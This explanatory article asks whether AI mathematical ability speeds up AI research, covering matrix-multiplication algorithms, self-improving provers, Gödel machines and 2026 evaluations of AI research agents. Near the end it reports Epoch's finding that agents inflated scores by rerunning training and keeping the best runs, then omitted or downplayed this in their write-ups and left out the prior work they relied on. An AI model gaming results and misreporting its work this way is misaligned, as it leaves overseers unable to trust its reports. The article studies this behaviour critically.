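If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. They combine to give 19, 22, 43 and 50, the correct entries of AB.

Saving one multiplication is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. The formulas still work in that case because they never swap the order of A and B in a product, and matrix products depend on order. To multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices, a program cuts each into four 512×512 blocks and does seven block multiplications instead of eight, which saves 12.5 percent. It can do each of those seven the same way, which raises the saving to 23 percent after two levels. After ten levels the blocks are single numbers. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the totals as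 1,073,741,824 multiplications for the ordinary method and 282,475,249 for Strassen's.

The drawback of Strassen's method is that it uses 18 additions per level, where the ordinary method uses 4. A computer has to do these additions, but theorists ignore them because they affect only the constant in front of the growth rate. "The additions sort of disappear," Quanta Magazine quotes the computer scientist Chris Umans as saying. Over ten levels, the method does about 1.69 billion additions, for a total of 1.97 billion operations, against 2.15 billion for the ordinary method. It therefore saves 74 percent of the multiplications but only 8 percent of the total operations. A program that stops after one level saves more of the total, 12 percent.

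Even that 12 percent is hard to achieve on a real chip. Graphics processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, so most of the ordinary method's additions take no extra time. Strassen's extra additions also move a lot of data. Multiplying two 2,048×2,048 blocks involves nearly 700 multiplications for every number the chip reads or writes, while adding them involves only one addition for every three numbers. Processors do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data from memory, so these additions are slow for the amount of arithmetic they do. They also increase rounding errors, which matter more in AI than in most computing because developers train models with low-precision numbers to save time. Strassen's method has been public for more than fifty years, but AI software still relies mainly on the ordinary one.

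### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Shmuel Winograd proved soon after Strassen's discovery that no method can multiply 2×2 matrices with fewer than 7 multiplications, so later researchers looked at larger blocks. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster methods into a game for AlphaTensor, a system based on AlphaZero. The board is a table that records which products of entries belong in which entries of the answer. Each move is one multiplication, which subtracts a pattern from the table, and the game ends when the table is all zeros. For 2×2 matrices, the ordinary method clears the table in 8 moves and Strassen's in 7. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) compares the game to a Rubik's Cube, except that a cube has 18 possible moves at each step and this game can have over a trillion.

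A finished game also proves that its multiplication method is correct, since anyone can multiply out the formulas and check. This made AlphaTensor's reward as reliable as Lean's. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where two levels of Strassen's algorithm take 49. The method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so it is useful in coding theory but not for training neural networks. Days after DeepMind's announcement, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from one of AlphaTensor's methods for 5×5 matrices and removed another multiplication.

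DeepMind also ran the game with a reward based on how long a method took on a particular chip. The methods AlphaTensor found this way multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 percent faster than the usual software on the same hardware. As before, the formulas were proofs that the methods were correct, but the gain in speed came from timing the methods on the chip.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches over computer programs. A Gemini model proposes changes to a program, a second program scores each new version, and the best versions become the next starting points. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 that doesn't depend on the unusual arithmetic AlphaTensor used. Neural networks use real numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so this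 method doesn't speed them up.

In the same announcement, DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had made Gemini's training 1 percent faster. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fast memory, so the software cuts them into tiles and loads these in turn. AlphaEvolve found better rules for choosing the tiles, which sped up one important routine by 23 percent. The chip spent less time waiting for data but did the same number of multiplications, so the gain had nothing to do with the 48 multiplications. If a 23 percent gain in one routine saved 1 percent overall, that routine must have taken about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also rewrote a low-level routine for the attention mechanism in transformers and made it about 32 percent faster.

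Nobody proved that these routines were the best possible. Google's engineers only needed to know that the new code gave the same answers and ran faster, which takes seconds to test. DeepMind reported that this cut the time needed to optimize such routines from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

The startup doubleAI has since claimed a larger gain of the same kind. According to Globes, it used a code generator to make one of Nvidia's main software libraries run 3.5 times as fast, and found many unknown bugs. Its founder, Amnon Shashua, says its agents generate many hypotheses and examine each one thoroughly. The figure comes from the company, and a speed-up of a single library is weak evidence of how long it takes to train a model.

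### OpenAI's exponent

While engineers tune routines for real chips, theorists study how the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows as n increases without limit. When n doubles, the ordinary method takes 8 times as much work and Strassen's takes 7 times as much. Since 8 is 2³ and 7 is about 2^2.807, their exponents are 3 and about 2.807. The lowest exponent that any method can approach, called ω, can't be less than 2 because the answer alone has n² entries. Many researchers had guessed that it was exactly 2.

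By August 2026 the best known upper limit on the matrix multiplication exponent was 2.371177. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, points out that more than three decades of work had improved a 1990 result, 2.3755, only in the third decimal place. Researchers were refining a single approach, Strassen's laser method, and earlier work had shown that even a broad generalization of it, applied to the usual starting point, could not give a limit below 2.3078. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve, an AI system, to design a better optimization program for the calculation that produces these limits.

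OpenAI lowered the limit to 9/4, or 2.25, in one of the manuscripts it released in October. Li traces the main idea back to the problem that led Strassen to invent the laser method. Strassen had an efficient way to compute two groups of products that look as if they should fit together into one large matrix multiplication. They don't, because an index that labels columns in one group labels rows in the other. If they had, Strassen would have had an exponent below 2.322. His laser method worked around the mismatch by giving up part of the structure, and he got 2.479. OpenAI's manuscripts show that the pieces can be made to fit if one takes many copies of the problem together, with an overhead that becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. This "untwisting" gives 2.322 from Strassen's starting point and 2.25 from a better one.

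OpenAI's argument doesn't produce a usable method. It has a Lean proof, but according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it doesn't identify a matrix size at which the new approach beats existing ones. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, has since written out an explicit algorithm, which gets c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications. With c = 10, his formula allows exponents down to about 2.367, just below the old record. With c = 100, it reaches about 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 only as c grows without limit. Each improvement needs bigger polynomials and more rounds of the construction, and Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous.

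Suppose, for illustration, that a new method took a million times n^2.25 steps and the ordinary one took n³. The new method would be faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. One matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries and would fill about 20 petabytes at two bytes each, while the matrices in today's language models have thousands or tens of thousands of rows. The constant of a million is invented, and nobody has shown that the real one is that small.

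On November 24 OpenAI published a 111-page preprint, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which claims that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 2.25. By its main theorem, any circuit that multiplies two n×n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) describes the strategy as proof by contradiction. In the preprint's argument, a faster method would make it possible to check that each of several separate lists has no repeated entries using smaller circuits than mathematicians had already proved necessary.

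The upper limit of 2.25 is now well established, since Lean accepted OpenAI's proof and Li and Pass have published proofs of their own. The lower limit is less certain. The Lean code for it covers only circuits without division, while the preprint makes the claim for circuits that may divide, and no one had independently reviewed the preprint when it appeared. OpenAI's warning about errors applies to the whole collection, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, and Xataka reports that the company withdrew three of the October papers because of a sign error. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) builds on the result but labels the conclusion that depends on it as an assumption.

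If the lower limit is right, no method can multiply n×n matrices in nearly n² steps, but this hardly constrains software designers. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, any method would need at least 3 million multiplications. Strassen's method uses 282 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that uses almost a hundred times fewer, nor does it show that one exists. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) adds that practical speed depends on constant factors, memory access, parallel computing and hardware design, none of which the exponent measures.

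thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes one commenter who thought the October result might have the most real-world impact of the whole release, and another who replied that nobody had yet found a situation in which it was faster. So far, its effects have been on other theorems. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026), for example, uses 9/4 in its running times for a kind of optimization over matrices, and those running times have the same enormous constants.

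### Theorems that AI has proved about learning

An AI could also help machine learning by proving theorems about training. A few such theorems date from 2025 and 2026, and they tend to be about simplified versions of what developers do.

In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro a recent paper about gradient descent, the version of SGD that uses all the data at every step. The paper examined when each step reduces the error by no more than the step before, for bowl-shaped problems. It proved that this always holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L is the sharpest curvature of the bowl, and can fail above 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro extended the proof to 1.5/L. By then, a revised version of the paper had already reached 1.75/L, which settled the question. Developers could do little with either result, since a neural network's error is not bowl-shaped and nobody knows its L in advance.

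Two months later Uijeong Jang and Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to answer an older question about a faster form of gradient descent, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983. Mathematicians knew how quickly the error falls under this method, but they could not prove that the weights settle at one final value. Jang and Ryu proved that they do. Developers had been using Nesterov's idea in neural networks for years, and they stop training when the budget runs out, whether or not the weights have settled.

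In December 2025 Mark Sellke and Steven Yin published a partial answer to an open problem in learning theory, using a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem is about whether more data always improves a method's average result, which is not true of some reasonable methods. Sellke and Yin reported that they asked GPT-5.2 Pro for a solution without suggesting an approach, then checked its work. The theorem covers standard statistical models, such as a bell curve with a known average and an unknown spread, and assumes that the data follow the model. Language model developers already had strong experimental evidence from their scaling laws that more text helps.

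Some of these efforts needed a lot of human steering. Rybin's *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* describes a theorem on how much computation it takes to multiply several matrices in a row. When Rybin asked OpenAI's o3 directly for the minimum number of multiplications in the smallest case, it gave nothing useful. The idea for the proof came from a longer conversation, after he had restricted the problem to a well-behaved class of algorithms.

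The larger results of 2026 have mostly been in other subjects. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists six fields in which GPT-6 Astra made discoveries, and neither learning theory nor optimization is among them. No laboratory has reported changing how it trains models because of an AI-proved theorem. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the theorems are new and laboratories keep their training methods secret.

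### Which gains came from proofs?

| How people reached the result | Case | Effect on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Proof alone | Strassen's seven multiplications | Little use in AI software |
| Proof alone | The exponent 9/4 | None at realistic sizes |
| Proof alone | AI theorems on gradient descent and learning | No reported change in practice |
| Derivation, then experiment | μP | Tuned a 6.7-billion-weight model for 7 percent of the cost of training it |
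| Derivation, then experiment | Muon | About half the compute of AdamW in Moonshot's tests |
| Search with a measured score | AlphaTensor's methods for particular chips | Large matrix products 10 to 20 percent faster |
| Search with a measured score | AlphaEvolve's routines | Gemini's training 1 percent faster |

The two largest gains came from derivations that people followed with experiments. Both derivations were short compared with a proof of an Erdős problem, and the hard part was choosing what to assume. Yang and Hu had to see that infinitely wide networks were a good guide to real ones, and Bernstein and Newhouse had to pick the right quantity to limit. Once they had made those choices, a theorem prover could have done either calculation.

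AlphaTensor's methods are partly like proofs, since each one is an identity that anyone can check. But when DeepMind wanted speed, it timed the methods on a chip instead of rewarding the system for using fewer multiplications.

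## Can an AI prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

If an AI could prove in advance that a change to itself was an improvement, it would need far fewer experiments, and mathematical ability would matter a great deal to AI research. Companies that build provers describe them as self-improving, but the term can mean that a prover trains on its own proofs, that a program rewrites its own code, or that a system writes new software along with a proof that the software works.

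### Provers that set their own exercises

Carina Hong described the parts of Axiom's planned AI mathematician to Thought Economics. A conjecturer proposes new statements and a prover tries to prove them. A knowledge base holds existing mathematics, so the system can tell whether a result is new. The system also looks for counterexamples to its conjectures and translates written mathematics into Lean. Axiom checks the proofs with its own Lean service and, according to Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026), also uses the service to train its models. Harmonic's recruiting flyer doesn't describe the steps in the company's loop.

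Suppose a prover can already prove sum_even, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. One round of such a loop might go like this:

1. The conjecturer starts from sum_even and proposes three statements: that the sum of two odd numbers is even, that the sum of an even and an odd number is even, and that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6.
2. The prover makes 100 attempts at each, and Lean checks them.
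3. Lean accepts 96 proofs of the first statement, none of the second, which is false, and 4 of the third.
4. The prover trains on the accepted proofs. The conjecturer trains on the third statement, because the prover could only just prove it.

In the next round the prover succeeds more often on statements like the third, so the conjecturer has to propose harder ones to find any that are barely provable.

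Dong and Ma built a loop like this in *STP* (2025). After generating 51.3 billion tokens in training, their system could prove 28.5 percent of the statements in a large Lean collection. The previous best was 13.1 percent, from a method that trains on successful proofs without inventing new statements. That method soon stops improving because it runs out of statements the prover can almost prove. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a prover that practices on 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Once it can prove the 100 theorems, it gets no further feedback, because small improvements don't bring it visibly closer to proving the conjecture. Dong and Ma's system was still weak at hard problems, and proved 8 of 644 from the Putnam Competition with up to 3,200 attempts at each.

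Hong says that conjecturing is harder to train than proving, because Lean can check a proof but no program can check whether a conjecture was worth making. Testing whether a conjecture is "barely provable" is a rough substitute, but long, pointless arithmetic can pass that test, so Dong and Ma filter out inelegant statements. Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics, however varied the starting statements are. Axiom seems to address this by looking for novelty. *Meet the 24-Year-Old Who Raised $64M to Build an AI Mathematician* (Harvey, 2025) summarizes an interview that mentions looking for proofs that connect two branches of mathematics for the first time.

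Such a loop could in theory go on for a long time. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network and link two of them if every prover of a given type finds them about equally hard. The conjecturer moves along the links. If theorems were arranged in a line, each round would add at most one at each end, but if each theorem led to two new ones, the rounds would add 2, 4, 8 and so on. Chen and Li prove that the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds if every finite set of theorems has enough links leading out of it. They assume, but don't prove, that mathematics meets this condition. They also point out that all the new theorems could be trivial variations, so they propose choosing conjectures that lead to as many different parts of the network as possible.

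*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a similar loop that rediscovered a research-level theorem, though the paper describes its main conjectures as "relatively natural" ones to make.

People still design these loops, so a better prover leads to recursive self-improvement only if its skill transfers to building AI. Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, an interview with Hong, describes a weaker kind of compounding, in which every checked proof joins the training data. This effect may also weaken, since a footnote suggests that a model's own proofs are probably worth a little less for training than proofs by people.

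The most direct link Hong draws between mathematical AI and AI research is through deep learning theory. She told Thought Economics that combining a strong mathematical system with a strong coding system might finally bring progress on parts of that theory. This would help AI developers only to the extent that the theory is useful to them, and most of their gains so far have come from other sources.

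### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that would change its own code once it had proved that the change was an improvement. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. Nobody has built a full version.

The program has two parts. One does the machine's ordinary work and earns rewards for doing it well, such as points for correct answers. The other searches for a piece of replacement code together with a proof that switching to it would be useful. The replacement can change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. Before switching, the machine must prove this:

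```
expected future reward if it switches now
    > expected future reward if it keeps its old code and goes on searching
```

Future reward means the sum of all rewards until the end of the machine's life, so the second line includes the reward from any improvement the old code would have found later. If waiting for a larger improvement were better than switching now, the inequality would be false, and the machine couldn't prove it as long as its axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber concludes that any switch the machine makes is the best available, relative to its axioms.

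Those axioms must describe everything the rewards depend on. They must cover the machine's hardware, its initial code, how it earns rewards, and probability. Engineers could write all of these down, because people designed the chip and the code. The axioms must also cover the environment, meaning what inputs the machine will receive in response to its actions.

Suppose the machine is a language model that loses a point for every mistake, and it is considering the normalization layer from the earlier example. It must prove that it will make fewer mistakes with the new layer, which depends on what people will ask it. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms needn't specify the environment exactly. They can give a set of possible environments, such as all those that some computer program could generate. But a set that broad will almost certainly include some in which the new layer does worse,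 so the machine can't prove that the layer helps in all of them. It could take an average instead, but the result would depend on how likely each environment is, which nobody knows. Narrower axioms, for instance that all questions follow a simple statistical pattern, might make the proof possible, but they would be false, so the proof would be no guide to how the layer performs for real users.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits the machine. Any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will pass over some good changes. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people couldn't do much either without a proof that a change is useful. But machine learning researchers adopted the optimizer Adam even though its proof of convergence was wrong, and they were right to, because their experiments showed that it worked.

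Schmidhuber did find changes that would be easy to prove useful. If the machine could make one of its subroutines twice as fast, and switching to the new version took almost no time, it could probably prove the change worthwhile without working out its future rewards.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the requirement for proof. They consider it impossible in practice to prove, for most changes to an AI system, that the change is beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests would seem to help an AI that writes code, but a tool designed for one setup may confuse it in another. They test each change on a benchmark instead.

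Their system is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The system never changed the language model. The agent could rewrite only the Python code around it, which contains the model's instructions and tools. The system started with one simple agent and kept an archive of its descendants. It repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few children.
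2. The parent reads the records of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the agents' changes in both of the team's experiments. In one, it also attempted tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. In the other, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search. On all of Polyglot, the first agent scored 14.2 percent and the best agent scored 30.7 percent. The drop from 38 to 30.7 suggests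 that the best agent's earlier score was partly luck, since the top scorer among many agents on the same 50 tasks is likely to be one that those tasks happened to suit. The SWE-bench gain may be inflated in the same way, because it was measured on a subset of at most 200 tasks.

Most of the gain was probably real, though. The agent that did best on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot. When the team replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. The new features were sensible and fairly ordinary. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a particular piece of text, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

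The team also tested whether the agents were getting better at improving agents. In one control experiment, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In another, the system always built on its latest version, and a bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. An agent that had to prove each change was an improvement could not have followed that path unless it could also prove that the lower scores would lead to higher ones later.

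This is real self-improvement, but only of the code around a fixed model. The system couldn't change how it chose parents or managed the archive. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the resulting agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent and worse than the best private ones. Zhang and colleagues hoped that later versions would rewrite their own training scripts, but didn't attempt this because training models takes so much compute. Each test would require a training run instead of a few dozen programming tasks.

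A later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do instead of by its own score. This is closer to what Schmidhuber wanted, since his inequality also includes the value of later rewrites. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates that value from agents it has already run, while a Gödel machine would derive it from axioms.

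### Proving that faster code gives the same answers

Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine has a practical counterpart. Suppose a program adds four numbers one after another. The chip needs three steps, because each addition waits for the one before. A faster version adds the first pair and the second pair at the same time and then combines them, which takes two steps. A short proof in Lean shows that the two versions agree:

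```
def slow (a b c d : Int) : Int := ((a + b) + c) + d
def fast (a b c d : Int) : Int := (a + b) + (c + d)

theorem same (a b c d : Int) : fast a b c d = slow a b c d := by
  unfold fast slow
  omega
```

The first two lines define the slow and fast versions for whole numbers, which Lean calls Int. The theorem states that they give the same result for all a, b, c and d. The proof replaces the names "fast" and "slow" with their definitions and uses the omega tactic for the arithmetic.

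The proof doesn't establish that the new version is faster on a real chip, but a programmer can time both versions in seconds. Together, the proof and the timing show that the new version is an improvement, and they need no axioms about the environment because both versions give the same answers for every input. An AI that rewrote its own software this way would know that it had become faster without becoming worse.

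Tests could also catch most mistakes, but they cover only some inputs. That matters more when an AI searches for the fastest code, because a routine that skips a rare case is faster and may pass every test. If the AI also had to prove that the new routine matched the old one, it couldn't gain speed this way. Speed combined with proof is therefore a good verifiable reward, since a clock measures the speed and Lean checks the proof.

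The theorem above holds for whole numbers, but neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds to a fixed number of digits. Take a = 0, b = 100,000,000, c = −100,000,000 and d = 1. The slow version gives 1. In the common 32-bit format, the fast version first computes −100,000,000 + 1, which rounds back to −100,000,000, so it gives 0. Fast routines for AI often reorder additions, so programmers can rarely prove that the new answers are identical. They can try to prove that the difference stays below some limit, but they need a training run to find out whether a difference of that size matters.

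Cryptographic code is easier to verify, because most of its calculations use whole numbers and have exact specifications. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, using a tool that translates the code into Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), engineers keep adding versions for particular chips, and the proofs adapt to the rewritten code. Son Ho, who works on the project, says the team is verifying code faster than it can write it.

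AI can also write code and its proof together. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a model does this in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier. When the verifier rejects an attempt, the model uses the feedback to repair the code or the proof.

Faster code saves compute that developers can use for more experiments, though it may save as little as the 1 percent that AlphaEvolve saved in Gemini's training. A model makes the same mistakes on verified code as it did on the old code.

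### What Axiom's 98.93 percent measures

The software benchmark that Hong mentioned to Madrona is Verina, according to Latent Space. It has 189 programming tasks in Lean, and Axiom's prover solved 187 of them.

Each task in Reservoir's *Verina* comes with an English description, a correct program, a formal specification and a proof. The benchmark scores models on writing the program, the specification and the proof, separately and in combination. Axiom's figure is for proofs alone, where the model gets a finished program and specification and has to prove that the program meets the specification. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification would be that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Because the program and specification are already written, this test leaves out the hardest part of verifying most software.

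Axiom measured the result itself and had not officially published it when Latent Space spoke to Hong in 2026. The comparisons make it look more impressive than it probably is. Latent Space reports a score of 4.9 percent for OpenAI's o3, but o3 came out in early 2025, and no later test of an OpenAI model on Verina is known. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* claims the top Verina score for the company's own prover, Aleph.

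Logical Intelligence also reports results on VeriSoftBench, a set of 100 tasks from real software. Aleph solved 94 percent, Harmonic's Aristotle 69 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65 percent. These are again the company's own figures, and it competes with Harmonic. But if they are roughly right, Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level on Olympiad problems, did only slightly better than a general model at verifying real programs. This only weakly supports the idea that mathematical skill makes a system much better at software.

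Menlo Ventures, an investor in Axiom, sees stronger signs of transfer. It says that the prover that got a perfect score on the Putnam showed early signs of skill at verifying software, although Axiom had not trained it on software engineering. This would be good evidence if independent researchers confirmed it. Even so, most AI research code is written in Python, not Lean, and runs on graphics processors.

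Some parts of AI research do resemble Verina's tasks. One is the earlier example of a program that removes duplicate web pages from the training text. If "duplicate" means "identical", the specification is that the output contains every page in the input exactly once and nothing else. A prover could verify such a program. It could also verify a program that splits text into tokens, by proving that joining the tokens always gives back the original text. Verifying these programs would be useful because a bug in either could spoil an expensive training run without anyone noticing.

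But most of the team's problems would remain. Near-duplicate pages also waste compute, and somebody has to decide how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates. Hong herself told Latent Space that people are bad at specifying everything they want. No proof about the program would show whether removing the duplicates lowers the model's error.

### Proofs about a trained model

Mathematics can show that one trained model is better than another if the team makes an assumption about the environment. Suppose the researcher trains one model with RMSNorm and another with her new normalization layer. She tests both on a million randomly chosen web pages that neither has seen, and records the share of next tokens each model predicts correctly on each page. On average, the share is half a percentage point higher for the model with the new layer.

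A standard theorem, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the average of many random samples is likely to differ from the true average. If the new model were no better on pages of this kind, she would see a lead this large less than 4 times in a million. Lean could check the proof. A Gödel machine could use the same argument, because Schmidhuber's design lets it treat its own observations as theorems.

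The conclusion assumes that the pages are a random sample of the text the model will face. It may no longer hold if people use the model mainly to ask questions, or if the web changes. It also covers only these two models, and another pair trained from different random starting weights might give the opposite result.

Above all, she could apply the inequality only after training both models, so the proof didn't save her any training. To replace the training runs, a proof would have to show from the code and training text which model would make fewer errors, and nobody knows how to do that for a language model.

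## Are the models that solve open problems also good at AI research?

Nobody can yet prove in advance which of two language models will make fewer errors, so an AI that does AI research has to run experiments and judge the results. In 2026 two groups tested how well leading models do this. Both tests included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the public models that proved the existence of non-sofic groups after OpenAI announced that it had a proof. Sol did much worse at AI research than it had at mathematics.

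### Mathematics scores and software scores

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also computes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and Sol scored 162. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

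These gaps are small. Epoch estimates that the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.1's lead in software equals less than three months of progress, and the difference between Astra's two scores equals about five months.

In May, Epoch found the opposite pattern in Anthropic's Claude models, which scored higher in software and lower in mathematics than they did overall. The software advantage had lasted through most generations, but the mathematics scores of two recent models were within a point of their overall scores.

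If mathematical skill carried over to programming by itself, a company that pulled ahead in mathematics should pull ahead in software too. The companies' scores look more like the result of what each one trains for. But this is weak evidence, because the scores don't show whether a skill carried over or was trained directly. Software engineering is also only one stage of AI research, so a test of the whole job has to include coming up with the idea and judging whether it worked.

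### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch has built a test of this kind, InnovationEval, and published its first results in October. The agent must invent a training method as good as one that people have already invented but the model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of reinforcement learning, as the method to match.

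Suppose a model writes a 200-token program that crashes because a loop runs one step too far. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the attempt a reward of 0 and makes all 200 tokens less likely, although perhaps only one was wrong. It doesn't use the error message, "index out of range". SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), shows the model this message and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of the failed program. The probability of the symbol "<=" might fall from 0.7 to 0.1, while the others hardly change. Training then moves the model's original probabilities toward the new ones, which mostly affects that one symbol. The paper calls the model that has seen the message a "self-teacher", because it is the same model with more information.

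Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline, no internet access, and 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 3,000 hours. To beat the baseline, an agent had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments, analyze the results and try again. Epoch compared the agent's gain over the baseline with SDPO's. For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose method scored 53.5 would have achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain.

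Sol achieved 35 percent on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from a trick that Epoch ruled out of scope. When Epoch removed the trick and compared scores after similar training time, 15 percent was left. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The trick was to repeat nearly identical training runs and keep the best. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same code give slightly different scores. Suppose a method leaves the average score unchanged, but chance typically moves each run about a point up or down. The best of 20 runs will then be nearly two points above the average, so the method will look like an improvement.

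Transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model during training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the models had relied on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything such an agent reports, which makes it much less useful. Repeated attempts would not help a prover pass off a false lemma in Lean, because the kernel would reject it each time.

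GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so testing them could no longer show whether a model would invent the method. Epoch tested them anyway, to see whether they could implement an idea they already knew. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although Astra had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the SDPO paper's score.

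A lack of ideas was therefore not the models' only problem. Someone who knows how SDPO works still has to choose many settings and decide whether a disappointing run means the method is bad or the code has a bug. Fable 5.1 apparently got this decision wrong, since it abandoned a method that works.

InnovationEval covers only one invention so far. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

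### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that have no single score. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, the field's main conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent each paper's main research question, and the original team graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The advantage of this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, is that the answer isn't on the internet and the judges have spent months on the question.

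One question was how the personas that a language model can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can fail when new records differ from the old ones, and the agent had to design a detector to warn of this.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. It could launch copies of itself as assistants and have AI reviewing tools review its drafts. The people running the test fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but didn't help with the research.

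The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the eleven study coauthors who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on detectors got a 1. They found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own starting hypotheses. The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into problems. The agent working on detectors tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on tests with artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but it spent them on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion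 "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

The agent working on personas had planned to explore for about 42 hours but stopped after five. It dropped two of its three methods after getting some positive results from the first. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

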